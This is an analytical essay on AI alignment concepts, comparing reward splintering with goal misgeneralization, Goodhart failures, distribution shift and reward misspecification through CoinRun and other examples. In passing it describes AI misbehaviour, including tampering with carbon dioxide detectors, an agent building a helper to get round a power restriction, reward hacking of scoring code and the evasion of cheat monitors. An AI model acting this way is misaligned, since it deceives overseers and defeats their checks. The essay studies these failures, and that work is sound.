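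Armstrong's later measure of splintering gives a different result. A skilled agent could run to the right-hand end and then go back for the coin, which would earn the full 1 under both R and R'. If R and R' each get a score of 0.5, the first term of the measure is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The most an agent can earn on the mixture is also 1, so the degree of splintering is zero. It rises to 0.5 only in levels where the agent can't get back, for example because it has dropped from a high ledge. Getting the coin first doesn't help, because that ends the level. In many levels, then, an agent could have satisfied both readings, and the standard agent missed the coin because it acted only on the first.

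The table doesn't specify which system has the model it describes. The obvious candidate is the policy network, but very little about it changed. Its input was the same kind of image as before, and nobody adjusted its weights during the test, so it didn't move to a refined model. If Trinh and colleagues are right, its internal features never included the coin. Such a network resembles the factory AI that left the training room before it could detect shape. It has only one of the two features, so there is only one natural way to extend its reward, and nothing splinters within its own model.

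The designers' model did not splinter either. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin on purpose, which they could do only because they already distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Even someone who had never thought about the difference would have understood the new levels at once, because the coin was still a coin.

The reward function didn't break down either. It is a few lines of code that reward the agent for touching the coin, wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues could call the agent's behaviour a failure because that code still gave a definite score in every test level. *CoinRun* defines model splintering as a change in conditions that makes once-valid definitions and concepts invalid, and it's hard to name a definition or concept in the game that became invalid.

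The evidence about the reward became ambiguous. Someone who could see both features, but knew only which training situations had earned a reward, couldn't tell whether to go for the coin or the right-hand end. The ACE agent was in that position after exploring its 50 levels, with two possible goals and a need for outside information to choose between them. Splintering therefore describes the situation of the repaired ACE agent better than that of the agent that failed.

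Armstrong distinguishes cases where only the AI's version of a reward splinters from cases where the human's does too. CoinRun belongs with the first kind, like the misplaced Lego block, since a human can see the error and more feedback fixes it. But to say that the standard agent's own version splintered, we would have to show that its network had a single concept covering both the coin and the right-hand end, and that this concept split when the coin was moved. Studies of the network's internals suggest that the agent may only have learned to go right.

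### What the other ideas explain

The experiment involves a covariate shift, because the coin's position changed but the correct reward for any given picture stayed the same. This explains why the agents began to fail when the coin moved and why more varied training helped. Reweighting the training levels couldn't have helped the original agents, because none of those levels had a moved coin. With a moved coin in 2 per cent of the levels, a designer preparing for a world where the coin always moves could give each of those levels a weight of 50.

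Distribution shift doesn't explain which changes are dangerous. Shah and colleagues' agents, trained with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, also faced a large shift, but it did them little harm. Splintering explains this by what their training ruled out. They had earned rewards short of the right end, so the goal couldn't be "reach the right end", and the remaining simple goal was the coin. Underspecification explains the difference just as well, and Langosco and colleagues use that term for CoinRun. Neither idea explains why the agents that failed went right instead of going for the coin. That depends on facts about the learner, such as how easy each rule is to learn.

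Goal misgeneralization describes agents that jumped over obstacles, dodged monsters and competently reached the wrong place. The concept also distinguishes between episodes that have the same effect on the coin rates, such as a run past the coin and the level where the standard agent stayed on the left because of the monsters. In that level, the agent reached neither the coin nor the right-hand end, so it wasn't competently pursuing either goal.

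ACE provides some evidence on a point where the definitions differ. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if quick tuning could get the agent to pursue the intended goal. The ACE agent improved considerably after 100,000 further time steps, one two-thousandth of the standard agent's 200 million. If its network was similar to the standard agent's, the network already had most of the skills it needed and the rest was quick to learn. This suggests that a network may meet the condition even if it has no internal representation of the coin.

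CoinRun is not an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because the agent didn't replace its model of the world. The training and test levels contained the same kinds of things: a character, a coin, walls and monsters. A list of their positions describes a test level as fully as a training level, so the map φ from new states to old ones would leave every state unchanged. The goal had to be extended to new arrangements of these objects, but it could still be expressed in the same terms.

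A different agent could have an ontological crisis in the same game even with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level. Suppose its designers write its goal in terms of coins, and it later learns that the game is a program that changes numbers in a computer's memory. Its new model contains memory locations but no coins, so the agent would have to work out which patterns of numbers count as getting a coin before it could plan.

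## Goodhart failures and misspecified rewards

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart failure" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end. The experiment would also have shown a Goodhart failure if the agent itself had separated the coin from that end while trying to score.

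"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" presents a basic model in which a regulator wants a high value of some goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M. The regulator sets a threshold and accepts every state of the world where M is above it. The link between G and M can break down in four ways: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Armstrong has described splintering as an example of the Goodhart problem, but in CoinRun the reward splintered even though no optimizer moved the coin. He has also described a Goodhart problem as a failure to extend a proxy to a new environment, which fits some of the four kinds much better than others.

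### A pumpkin on a bad scale

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high measurement also selects for measurement error. Suppose a village fair gives a prize for the heaviest pumpkin, but its scale is unreliable. Let G be a pumpkin's true weight in kilograms above the average, and let N be the scale's error, so that the scale shows

M = G + N.

G and N are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One pumpkin reads 3. It might really be 3 kilograms above average, but two moderate deviations are more likely than one extreme deviation. The probability that its true weight is g is proportional to

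exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(3 − g)²/2) = exp(−(g − 1.5)² − 2.25).

This is symmetric around 1.5, so the pumpkin's expected weight is 1.5 kilograms above average, half of what the scale shows. (A mean of 0 and a variance of 1 are not enough to give this answer. If the error were always either +1 or −1, with equal probability, the expected weight would be about 2.)

If the judges keep every pumpkin with a reading above 3, they keep about 1.7 per cent of the pumpkins at the fair. Those pumpkins have an average reading of 3.5 but weigh, on average, only 1.75 above the mean. The correlation between reading and weight is 0.71 for all the pumpkins but only 0.31 for those kept.

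The pumpkin example is a clear counterexample to the idea that every Goodhart failure is a form of splintering. "Weight" and "reading" mean what they did before, nobody has a new model, and no new kind of pumpkin has arrived. The winners are unusual, but they were at the fair all along, and halving the reading gives the right expected weight for them as it does for every other pumpkin. A judge who knew how bad the scale was could have predicted the shortfall. In Armstrong's terms, nothing has left E, so there is no situation in which two refactorings could differ.

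The remedy also differs, because the judges can reduce the error without deciding what "heavy" means. If they averaged four weighings of each pumpkin, the variance of the error would fall to a quarter, and a pumpkin with an average reading of 3 would have an expected weight of 2.4. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of Goodhart effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric will differ from the goal at the extremes. It is also often harmless, since the pumpkin with the highest reading is still the judges' best choice.

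### Beyond the range of the data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal doesn't hold. This can happen because the model of that relationship was too simple. Suppose x bags of fertilizer add x − x²/20 tonnes of wheat to a field's harvest. A farmer who has never used more than one bag finds that a bag adds 0.95 tonnes and concludes that each bag is worth about a tonne. The harvest gains the most, 5 tonnes, from ten bags. But if the farmer uses as much fertilizer as possible, he might use 20 bags, which would add nothing.

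The other cause is a change in how the world or the instrument works. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so the relationship between measured wind and storm damage changes at the top of the scale.

Splintering describes these cases well. The farmer's E contains fields with up to one bag of fertilizer, where "a point per bag" and "a point per tonne" are nearly the same reward. Both are simple, but at 20 bags the first gives 20 points and the second gives none. Like the ideal gas law, the gauge works well inside its range and badly outside it. Only the proxy has become unreliable, though. The farmer still knows what wheat is, so these failures are like the misplaced Lego block and unlike Homer's honour.

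Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent got beyond the range of its experience by its own efforts. Its world, Tree Gridworld, is a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with 10 trees, and each tree it chops earns one point. When n trees are left, the probability that a new one appears at the next step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million. With nine trees standing, a new one appears in about 29 of every 100 steps. With one tree standing the figure is about 9, and with none the agent has to wait a million steps on average. An agent does best by leaving most of the trees alone and chopping about as fast as they grow back.

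While the agent still chopped poorly, the grid usually had 10 trees. As it improved, it reduced the grid to only a few trees, a situation it had never encountered, where faster chopping meant less reward later. In most copies of the world, it cut down every tree. Much later, it learned to chop only when there were at least seven trees.

The case fits extremal Goodhart, because pursuing fast chopping led to conditions where it no longer went with high reward. It also has a causal element, since the agent's own actions slowed the regrowth. It fits reward splintering only loosely, because "a point for each tree" had the same meaning throughout, and it was the agent's link between chopping fast and doing well that stopped holding.

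In the accompanying post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah's group uses the experiment to argue that such failures don't depend on a division between training and deployment. An agent that never stops learning always acts on what it learned in the past, so every new moment tests how well that learning generalizes. One reader thought the agent had done well, since it made the mistake once and learned from it. That is fair for the version in which trees could grow back from nothing, but in the version where they couldn't, the agent had no second chance.

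### Windmills and hacked detectors

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, someone who uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without uncertainty or mistaken beliefs. A builder who understands the effect perfectly will still get less wind than the measurements showed before construction, and the meaning of "wind speed" does not change.

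The outcome needn't be bad, either. Suppose general test-taking skill accounts for half the variation in pupils' scores on each of two tests, and separate kinds of knowledge account for the rest. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.5. If a teacher coaches every pupil to the same high level of test-taking skill, the correlation falls to zero, although the pupils may do better on both tests. The scores no longer predict each other, but neither has become ambiguous.

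Regulators can also change the metric directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an AI that does the same by tampering with carbon dioxide detectors. If it feeds the detectors a false signal, they may show 280 parts per million while the air still contains 420.

Whether tampering with the detectors splinters the reward depends on whether the designers' model included tampering. If it didn't, "low carbon dioxide" and "low readings" are both natural refactorings of the reward, and they disagree once the AI interferes with a detector. If the designers knew about tampering, had no better measure and rewarded low readings anyway, then tampered detectors are part of their E. The reward already has a value there, so it doesn't splinter. Both cases are Goodhart failures because the AI destroys the link between the readings and the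 carbon dioxide level.

Armstrong and Gorman's other example is attainable utility, a measure by Turner and colleagues of how well an agent could achieve various goals from its present position. An agent that has to keep this measure steady will usually avoid gaining power or causing large side effects. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this holds in typical situations but not in general. For example, an agent might build a robot that shares its aims and limit its own abilities to compensate. Its attainable utility would stay the same, but the two together would have more power.

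Armstrong and Gorman call this the splintering of the concepts of power and side effects. They add that we could equally say the concepts are intact and only their correlation with attainable utility has broken. That second description nearly matches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, but leaves out the cause. The case is a Goodhart failure if the agent built the helper to get round the restriction, because optimization then broke the correlation. It is not one if someone else built the helper for unrelated reasons, even though the same correlation broke.

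### Cobras

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a story about colonial India, where British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the number of cobras increased. The girl who got raisins for pointing at dogs produced a similar effect on a smaller scale.

The cobra reward is a natural example of model splintering, because "a rupee per dead cobra" and "a rupee per wild cobra removed" were equivalent until people began farming cobras. But an adversary can also exploit measurement error. Suppose a city hires whichever firms score highest in an inspection, and each score is the firm's quality plus luck. A lobbyist has 100 client firms, which compete with 100 rivals of the same quality, and half of each group will be lucky. If the lobbyist can foresee the luck, withdraw the unlucky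 clients and persuade the lucky rivals not to apply, 50 lucky clients will compete with 50 unlucky rivals, and the city will hire only the lobbyist's clients. The change in the pool of applicants is a distribution shift, but "quality" and "score" are as clearly defined as before.

Sorting the cases by both definitions gives every combination except the uninteresting one:

| Case | Optimization breaks the link (Goodhart) | The reward splinters |
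|---|---|---|
| The heaviest pumpkin on a bad scale | Yes | No |
| The farmer uses 20 bags of fertilizer | Yes | Yes |
| Windmills slow the wind | Yes | No |
| The AI tampers with detectors, which nobody foresaw | Yes | Yes |
| The AI tampers with detectors, as the designers knew it might | Yes | No |
| People farm cobras for the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers move the coin in CoinRun | No | Yes |
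| "Honour" splits into several meanings | No | Yes |

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Developers often train a language model with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and heavy optimization can exploit its errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that as optimization increased, true reward rose at first and then fell.

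Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparison data helps. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its judgments as the truth. They then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated up to 8,192 answers, selected the one a small model scored highest, and scored that answer with the large model. They varied the number of answers to find the highest true reward each small model could reach.

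This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40 per cent, and doubling the gain achieved at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

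In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain is about √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers from its original ones. Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain no more information to use, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a K of about 8. Ignoring the theory's constants, this exceeds log M for 600 comparisons (6.4) but not for 300,000 (12.6).

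Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among normally distributed quantities using noisy comparisons, much like picking a pumpkin with an inaccurate scale. The comparison suggests that limited and noisy data account for much of the shortfall. We can explain this part of over-optimization without assuming that any concept breaks down.

The pumpkin example can't explain a fall in true reward, because the expected weight is always half the reading, so a higher reading always means a higher expected weight. A constant error can't explain it either. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly.

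Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded such a fall, although their reward came from a general language model grading answers against a list of criteria rather than from a trained reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, both the judge used in training and a stronger judge graded its answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

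True value can fall as the proxy rises even when no concept has splintered. Suppose the scale at the fair sticks once in every thousand weighings and adds 10 kilograms. Almost every pumpkin that reads 10 kilograms above average will then be an ordinary pumpkin on a stuck scale, and the judges would do better to choose one that reads 3 kilograms above average. True weight falls at the highest readings, although the meaning of "weight" is still clear.

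The answers themselves are better evidence, because Yang and colleagues found that they had become less varied and looked like templates late in training. The criteria included general ones such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy with a standard layout whatever the content. This looks like a real separation between features that used to go together, and so like extremal Goodhart. When the researchers left out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, the fall on science questions shrank to between 16 and 18 points. The change made the proxy harder to exploit, and nobody had to identify which concept had broken.

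### Did the bad behaviour score well?

Reward misspecification is an error in the reward function itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search for information and answer questions. Its hand-written reward gave separate points for searching a lot, citations that looked well grounded and the right format. As the agent did what the reward encouraged, its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

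*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Richard Ngo, 2022) classifies failures by how the original reward function would score them. If a system behaves competently but badly in a new environment, a high score means that the reward was misspecified (outer misalignment), while a low score means goal misgeneralization (inner misalignment). For example, an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun gets no reward for doing so, so its failure is goal misgeneralization.

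Shah and colleagues make a similar division by comparing what the designers want, the reward they write, and the goal that best describes the system's behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the first two, as with the search agent, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two, as with the CoinRun agent.

The AI with the hacked detectors doesn't fit either category well. It gets a high reward from the signal it corrupted, but an intact copy of the reward system would give it a low one. Ngo puts tampering in a category of its own. He doubts that AIs often acquire bad goals this way, because tampering is complicated enough that an AI would probably attempt it only if it already had a bad goal.

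It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from goal misgeneralization or a misspecified reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. This looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same for theft. But the people who rated answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make the reward misspecified.

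Shah and colleagues suggest asking how InstructGPT's raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization; otherwise, the reward was misspecified. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues left the case unresolved. They expect such failures to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated.

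### One failure to communicate?

Armstrong thinks misspecification and goal misgeneralization are variations of the same problem, in which the designer has failed to communicate an implicit understanding of the goal to the AI. He says inner alignment might be an exception, but he has come to doubt that it is independent of the other two.

This works well for CoinRun, whose designers never conveyed that they cared about the coin and not its position. Similarly, the search agent's designers never conveyed that they cared more about correct answers than about busy searching. It works less well for the agent that collected useless shields, because its training rewards had already ruled out that goal. That failure could also be called one of communication, like a pupil misreading a correct instruction, but it needs a different remedy. A teacher gives more practice to a pupil who misreads an instruction,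 but rewrites the instruction if it was wrong. More practice with the search agent's reward would only have made it better at earning points for the wrong behavior.

Nate Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization". In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), he imagines two AIs that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. One has a goal it might call happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful, it fills everyone with opiates and locks them in separate fortified cells. The other AI wants a mixture of things other than happiness, such as energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training. When it becomes powerful, it pursues those things and devotes few resources to people.

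Soares thinks the task with the opiate AI is to make its concept match ours even in extreme cases, while the task with the energy AI is to get it to care about one concept at all. He compares the energy AI to primates that became intelligent and invented condoms. The primates barely had a concept of genetic fitness and weren't pursuing it, so they hadn't extended that concept badly.

Splintering describes the opiate AI, whose concept of happiness agreed with ours about flowers but not about drugs. The energy AI had no such concept to splinter. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the standard CoinRun agent never represented the coin, that agent is closer to the energy AI, even though CoinRun is a standard example of splintering.

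Soares also warns against assuming that smarter AIs will solve the problem by understanding us better. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count as making them happy. The difficulty is getting an AI to pursue the concept it understands. Concept extrapolation therefore has to find the right concept and then get the AI to pursue it. The second step was easy in Armstrong's CoinRun experiment because the chosen candidate became the agent's new reward.

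One reader defended the term "misgeneralization", arguing that "generalization" merely describes an AI getting rewards in some situations and then acting in others, while "mis" expresses the programmer's disappointment, as when she complains that her software did the wrong thing. Another reader preferred "malgeneralization", because "misgeneralization" suggests that there was a natural, correct generalization for the AI to miss. This implication is a particular problem in cases of splintering, because a reward with several natural refactorings has no correct one until somebody chooses one.

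A member of Langosco's group replied that the opiate AI is a case of misspecification and only the energy AI is a case of misgeneralization. An AI rewarded for making people happy does well on the training objective if it makes them happy with drugs. But another reader thought it mattered whether the people in the cells really are happy. The opiate AI would score well if the reward came from a device that detects smiles, but terribly if it came from asking people in advance whether they wanted such a life. We can't classify the failure without deciding what "happy" means in a situation that training never covered.

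### When the old reward has several extensions

Ngo raised this difficulty about his own test, which requires applying the original reward in the new environment. That is easy if the environment is similar to training. After a large shift, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators, and the two failures become harder to distinguish.

In Armstrong's factory example, the same behaviour can come from a misspecified reward or from an AI pursuing the wrong goal. The factory contains 100 rubes, 100 bleggs and the ten red furred cubes, and the AI paints all the bleggs red. If the training reward was for red objects, painting scores 210, the highest possible, and the reward was misspecified. If the reward was for smooth objects, painting leaves the score at 100, while shaving everything would have raised it to 210, so the AI pursued the wrong goal. The manager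 is equally annoyed in both cases, and the training data fit both diagnoses equally well.

CoinRun avoids the problem because its reward is code that still runs when the coin moves. People's judgements don't automatically cover new situations in this way. The classification by score is therefore least reliable when the reward has splintered.

Ngo proposes classifying failures by their cause instead. A failure is outer misalignment if incorrect rewards in training were mainly responsible, and inner misalignment if the learner's own biases were. In principle, we could measure how much we would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the bad behaviour, without having to extend the reward to the new situation.

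The obvious change for the search agent is to stop giving it points for searching and citing when its answer is wrong. Correcting rewards would not have helped the original CoinRun agents, because every reward they received was already right, so they needed new levels to train on. The case of the painted bleggs is still hard to classify. The AI's training rewards contained no errors, but we can say that a bias towards colour misled the AI only if the manager would have preferred another reading.

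Ngo admits that both causes contribute to everything a system does, so the classification is a matter of degree. It also depends on the tools available. If developers learned to reward a network for its internal activity as well as its behaviour, they could correct some failures that they must now attribute to the learner's biases, and those failures would then count as errors in the reward.

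## Does splintering unify these failures or rename them?

Armstrong has never written out his case for unification as a formal argument, but we can reconstruct one from his posts and talks:

1. In each kind of failure, features that went together in training later separate.
2. We can write each separation as a refinement that leaves the original reward with several natural refactorings.
3. Failures with the same structure can share a remedy.

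Rohin Shah, later the first author on a paper about goal misgeneralization, described splintering in a 2020 Alignment Newsletter summary as a problem that seems to underlie many others in AI safety. He liked that it goes further than saying a system is out of distribution, because we can compare the AI's old model with its new one. He thought this could be a fruitful approach for people who want to treat ambiguity in new situations more formally.

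Shah's summary also broadens the idea. He wrote that a model splinters when one environment in a coarse model corresponds to several in a finer one, as when "a litre of gas" becomes either a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. Under Armstrong's definition, that is only a refinement. A reward for each litre of gas in a warehouse has the same value whichever gas is in the tanks, so the reward doesn't splinter. If every refinement counted as splintering, the argument's premises would be easy to satisfy but uninformative, so it is more useful to test the stricter definition.

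### Six cases

| Case | Distribution shift | Reward splintering | Ontological crisis | Goal misgeneralization | Goodhart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves in CoinRun | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs sees a white cat | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| An agent that must preserve "total rest mass" learns special relativity | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
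| "Honour" splits into several meanings | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| A pumpkin reads 3 on a bad scale | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| An AI tampers with carbon dioxide detectors | Yes | Only if the designers hadn't foreseen it | No | Disputed | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier has a goal, and Ngo puts tampering in a separate category. The honour example is arguably an ontological crisis, because Homer's ontology may have contained honour as a single thing. The agent with the rest-mass goal can't misgeneralize, because nothing shows which total its programmers meant.

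No two columns match, so none of these ideas is just another name for another. Distribution shift comes closest to splintering, but the rest mass example involves splintering without a distribution shift, and the reddish-purple rubes shift the distribution without splintering the reward.

The rest-mass case also conflicts with a later statement of the theory. Franklin and colleagues say that the only concepts that don't splinter are those that people can formalize mathematically. Newtonian physicists had a formula for total rest mass, the sum of the rest masses of the parts, but the concept still splintered because the formula was only approximately true of the world.

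### Do the features always separate?

The pumpkin example is the clearest exception to the first premise. Franklin and colleagues list Goodhart problems among the applications of concept extrapolation, but the judges at the village fair have no concept to extrapolate.

In the slides for his talk on generalised models, Armstrong restated ten topics in AI safety in terms of splintering. He described a Goodhart problem as the splintering of "measure used = desired behaviour". At the fair, however, the reading never equalled the weight, but the two were less closely correlated among the pumpkins the judges kept, so we could say they partly separated.

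But selection often weakens correlations without causing any confusion. School grades predict university grades fairly well across all applicants, but less well among students at a selective university, because nearly all of them had high grades at school. No concept breaks down when the university selects these students. If a weaker correlation is enough to count as splintering, then splintering is no longer a sign that anyone needs to reconsider a goal.

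The first premise has an exception for each of the other ideas too. The agents in Monster Gridworld had already seen during training that shields and reward did not always go together. The agent that wanted to stand at the right end of the corridor had an ontological crisis in which its goal kept one clear meaning. The traffic camera with a dirty lens failed because of a distribution shift, although everyone still agreed on what a car was. So the premise does not hold in general for any of the four older ideas.

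These exceptions suggest a more modest use for splintering. Doctors classify infections by the organ affected, as in pneumonia or meningitis, and also by whether the cause is bacterial or viral. "Bacterial" can't replace "pneumonia", because some pneumonia is viral and some bacterial infections are in the brain. But doctors can use it to judge whether an antibiotic is likely to help. Similarly, "splintered" can be used to mark failures that can't be fixed without new information about what people want. The factory AI, for example, needs to find out what its manager wants done with furred cubes. The judges need a better scale, the shield-collecting agents need longer episodes, and the traffic camera needs cleaning, none of which requires such information.

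Splintering does well on the separation test because it distinguishes cases that each older idea groups together. It does less well on the translation test because it applies to only some ontological crises and some Goodhart failures, so it can't replace either term.

### A signal to stop and ask

The best practical argument for grouping the splintered cases is that an AI could respond to all of them in the same way at first. Researchers have proposed cautious designs such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random among, say, the top tenth of its ordinary plans instead of always taking the very best. Armstrong objected in 2020 that such designs don't indicate when to be more cautious. The quantilizer uses the same fraction whether its plans concern ordinary rubes or red furred cubes. He proposed that an AI should become conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when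 it splinters a lot.

An AI could also use this signal to decide when to ask for help, which matters because human answers are slow and expensive. Suppose a delivery to the factory contains 100 ordinary rubes, 50 reddish-purple ones and ten red furred cubes. An AI that asks about every unfamiliar object will ask 60 questions, while one that asks only when natural refactorings conflict will ask only about the ten furred cubes. Since those cubes are all alike, one question may be enough.

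One of Armstrong's readers compared refining a model to feeling surprised, and reward splintering to feeling torn. We would want a human assistant who felt either way to slow down or ask for help, and the reader thought we should want the same from an AI. This advice applies to the moved coin, the unforeseen tampering and the change in rest mass, although each falls under a different older idea.

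Splintering can also distinguish an AI's error from human uncertainty, which the other ideas do less well. Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties to Croatia and to Yugoslavia may have rarely conflicted before Croatia declared independence in 1991. An AI with a perfect record of everything the person had said and done might still not be able to tell which side to support, because the person might not have known either. By contrast, anyone who watches the CoinRun agent run past the coin can say what it did wrong. Goal misgeneralization and Goodhart failure both presuppose an intended goal, so neither term covers the Croatian's problem.

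The signal works only if the AI can detect the separation. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the standard CoinRun agent never represented the coin, it could not have done so. Holtman thought uncertainty measures were great for suppressing many kinds of failure, but he warned that anyone expecting them to catch every bad situation would be disappointed. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree and that he was more interested in automating what the AI does next.

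### A language that can describe anything

Armstrong's formalism can describe almost any change of model, which makes much of the second premise easy to satisfy but is also a weakness. Armstrong warned in 2020 that "cure-alls cure nothing". He wasn't sure the formalism was more than a thinking tool, and he told Filan on AXRP that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy".

His slides list Turing machines, neural networks, set theory and Bayesian updating as other universal frameworks, then set four requirements for his own. It should be universal, achieve this easily, cover transitions between models, and make those transitions understandable to people. He credited the formalism with "easy universality" but judged that transitions were "not so easy to understand". A unified theory of these failures depends mainly on that last requirement.

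The formalism can also describe a success and a failure in identical terms. The standard CoinRun agent and the ACE agent both learned from the same kind of rewarded levels, then encountered levels where the coin had been moved. The same refinement and the same two refactorings describe both cases, yet the ACE agent turned back for the coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. So a splintered reward creates a risk of failure, but we need other facts to explain why only the standard agent failed.

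A general language can still be useful. Coordinates can describe any curve, and they let mathematicians solve geometry problems with algebra. Armstrong said he built his formalism partly so that no change of ontology would involve objects too different to compare. He also hoped that some methods of extrapolation would lead to theorems about when those methods fail. Such theorems would answer the objection, because we would learn something from them about ontological crises or moved coins that we didn't already know when we described those cases in the formalism.

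The rest of the account depends mostly on what "natural" means. In Armstrong's example, each image shows two digits with eight distinctive curves in all. Each curve can look as it does in a zero or as it does in a one, which gives 2^8 = 256 patterns. The labelled images contain only two of these patterns, all zero and all one. A rule may label each of the other 254 patterns either way, so 2^254 rules fit the labelled data, a 77-digit number. Only eight of those rules depend on a single curve. Deciding that natural rules use one curve therefore eliminates nearly all the candidates before the formalism is applied.

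Unlabelled images can help, as Armstrong found, by revealing that the top and bottom digits vary separately. That leaves two features and two unlabelled combinations, so four rules still fit:

- The top digit is zero.
- The bottom digit is zero.
- Both digits are zero.
- At least one digit is zero.

CoinRun has four possible rewards: for reaching the coin, for reaching the right-hand end, for reaching the end with the coin, and for reaching either one. The last two are hardly more complicated than the first two. ACE produced two candidates, and most people would agree that these were the sensible ones. But those people know what games are like, and Armstrong's definition doesn't explain how to reach the same agreement about honour.

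### What the common description leaves out

An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that falls into lava can have the same splintered reward. Langosco and colleagues count only the first as goal misgeneralization, because that agent still has its skills. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that has lost its skills usually does limited damage, while one that has kept them can pursue the wrong goal until someone stops it.

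The common description also leaves out whether anyone was trying to separate the features. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin and it stayed where they put it, so a designer who trains the agent on enough moved coins can expect the problem to go away. The cobra breeders would look for a way around a new rule, so a patch that works at first may fail later.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes language models that cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and suggests repairing the scoring code instead. This advice makes sense only because the model is searching for weaknesses.

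Armstrong could add the agent's skills and whether an optimizer is present to his description of each case. The description would then lose no information, but it would restate the old distinctions between goal misgeneralization, incompetence and Goodhart failure in more words.

Armstrong's one possible exception to the view that alignment problems merge is inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue its training objective instead of another goal it learned during training. When he announced the CoinRun result in 2023, he doubted even this exception, because the choice of solution to outer alignment (choosing the right objective) affects how hard inner alignment is.

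That may be true, but two problems can affect each other without being the same. A heavier engine makes a car harder to stop, and engineers still design engines and brakes separately. The exception is also larger than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues, writing about the same experiment, say that "inner alignment problem" is another name for a mismatch between the objective an agent pursues and the one it was trained for. By that definition, the CoinRun agent has an inner alignment problem, so the possible exception includes the leading example of the rule. Armstrong may have meant something narrower, since some researchers reserve the term for learned systems that run their own internal search for ways to achieve a goal, which the CoinRun agent may not do.

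### Do the remedies transfer?

The third premise matters most to anyone deciding what to work on. Each of the main remedies has requirements that only some of the splintered cases meet.

Minimax regret trains an agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return, so nobody has to know in advance what the proxy goal is or which levels expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do assume that the agent can train on those levels once the method finds them, and that the reward there is reliable. The moved coin meets both conditions. The shields probably do too, because longer episodes still give a point for each apple. So this remedy can work for goal misgeneralization whether or not the reward has splintered.

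Minimax regret can't work for honour. Suppose a policy raises people's reputation by 8 points and their integrity by 2, and the best possible result for either is 10. The policy's regret is 2 if honour means reputation, but 8 if it means integrity. An adversary searching for the situation with the greatest regret would have no way to choose between these numbers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified in rare situations and still encourage safe behaviour. Armstrong is working on a similar problem, so the two approaches might complement each other, with minimax regret finding the revealing situations when the reward is known and ACE finding candidate rewards when the situations are known.

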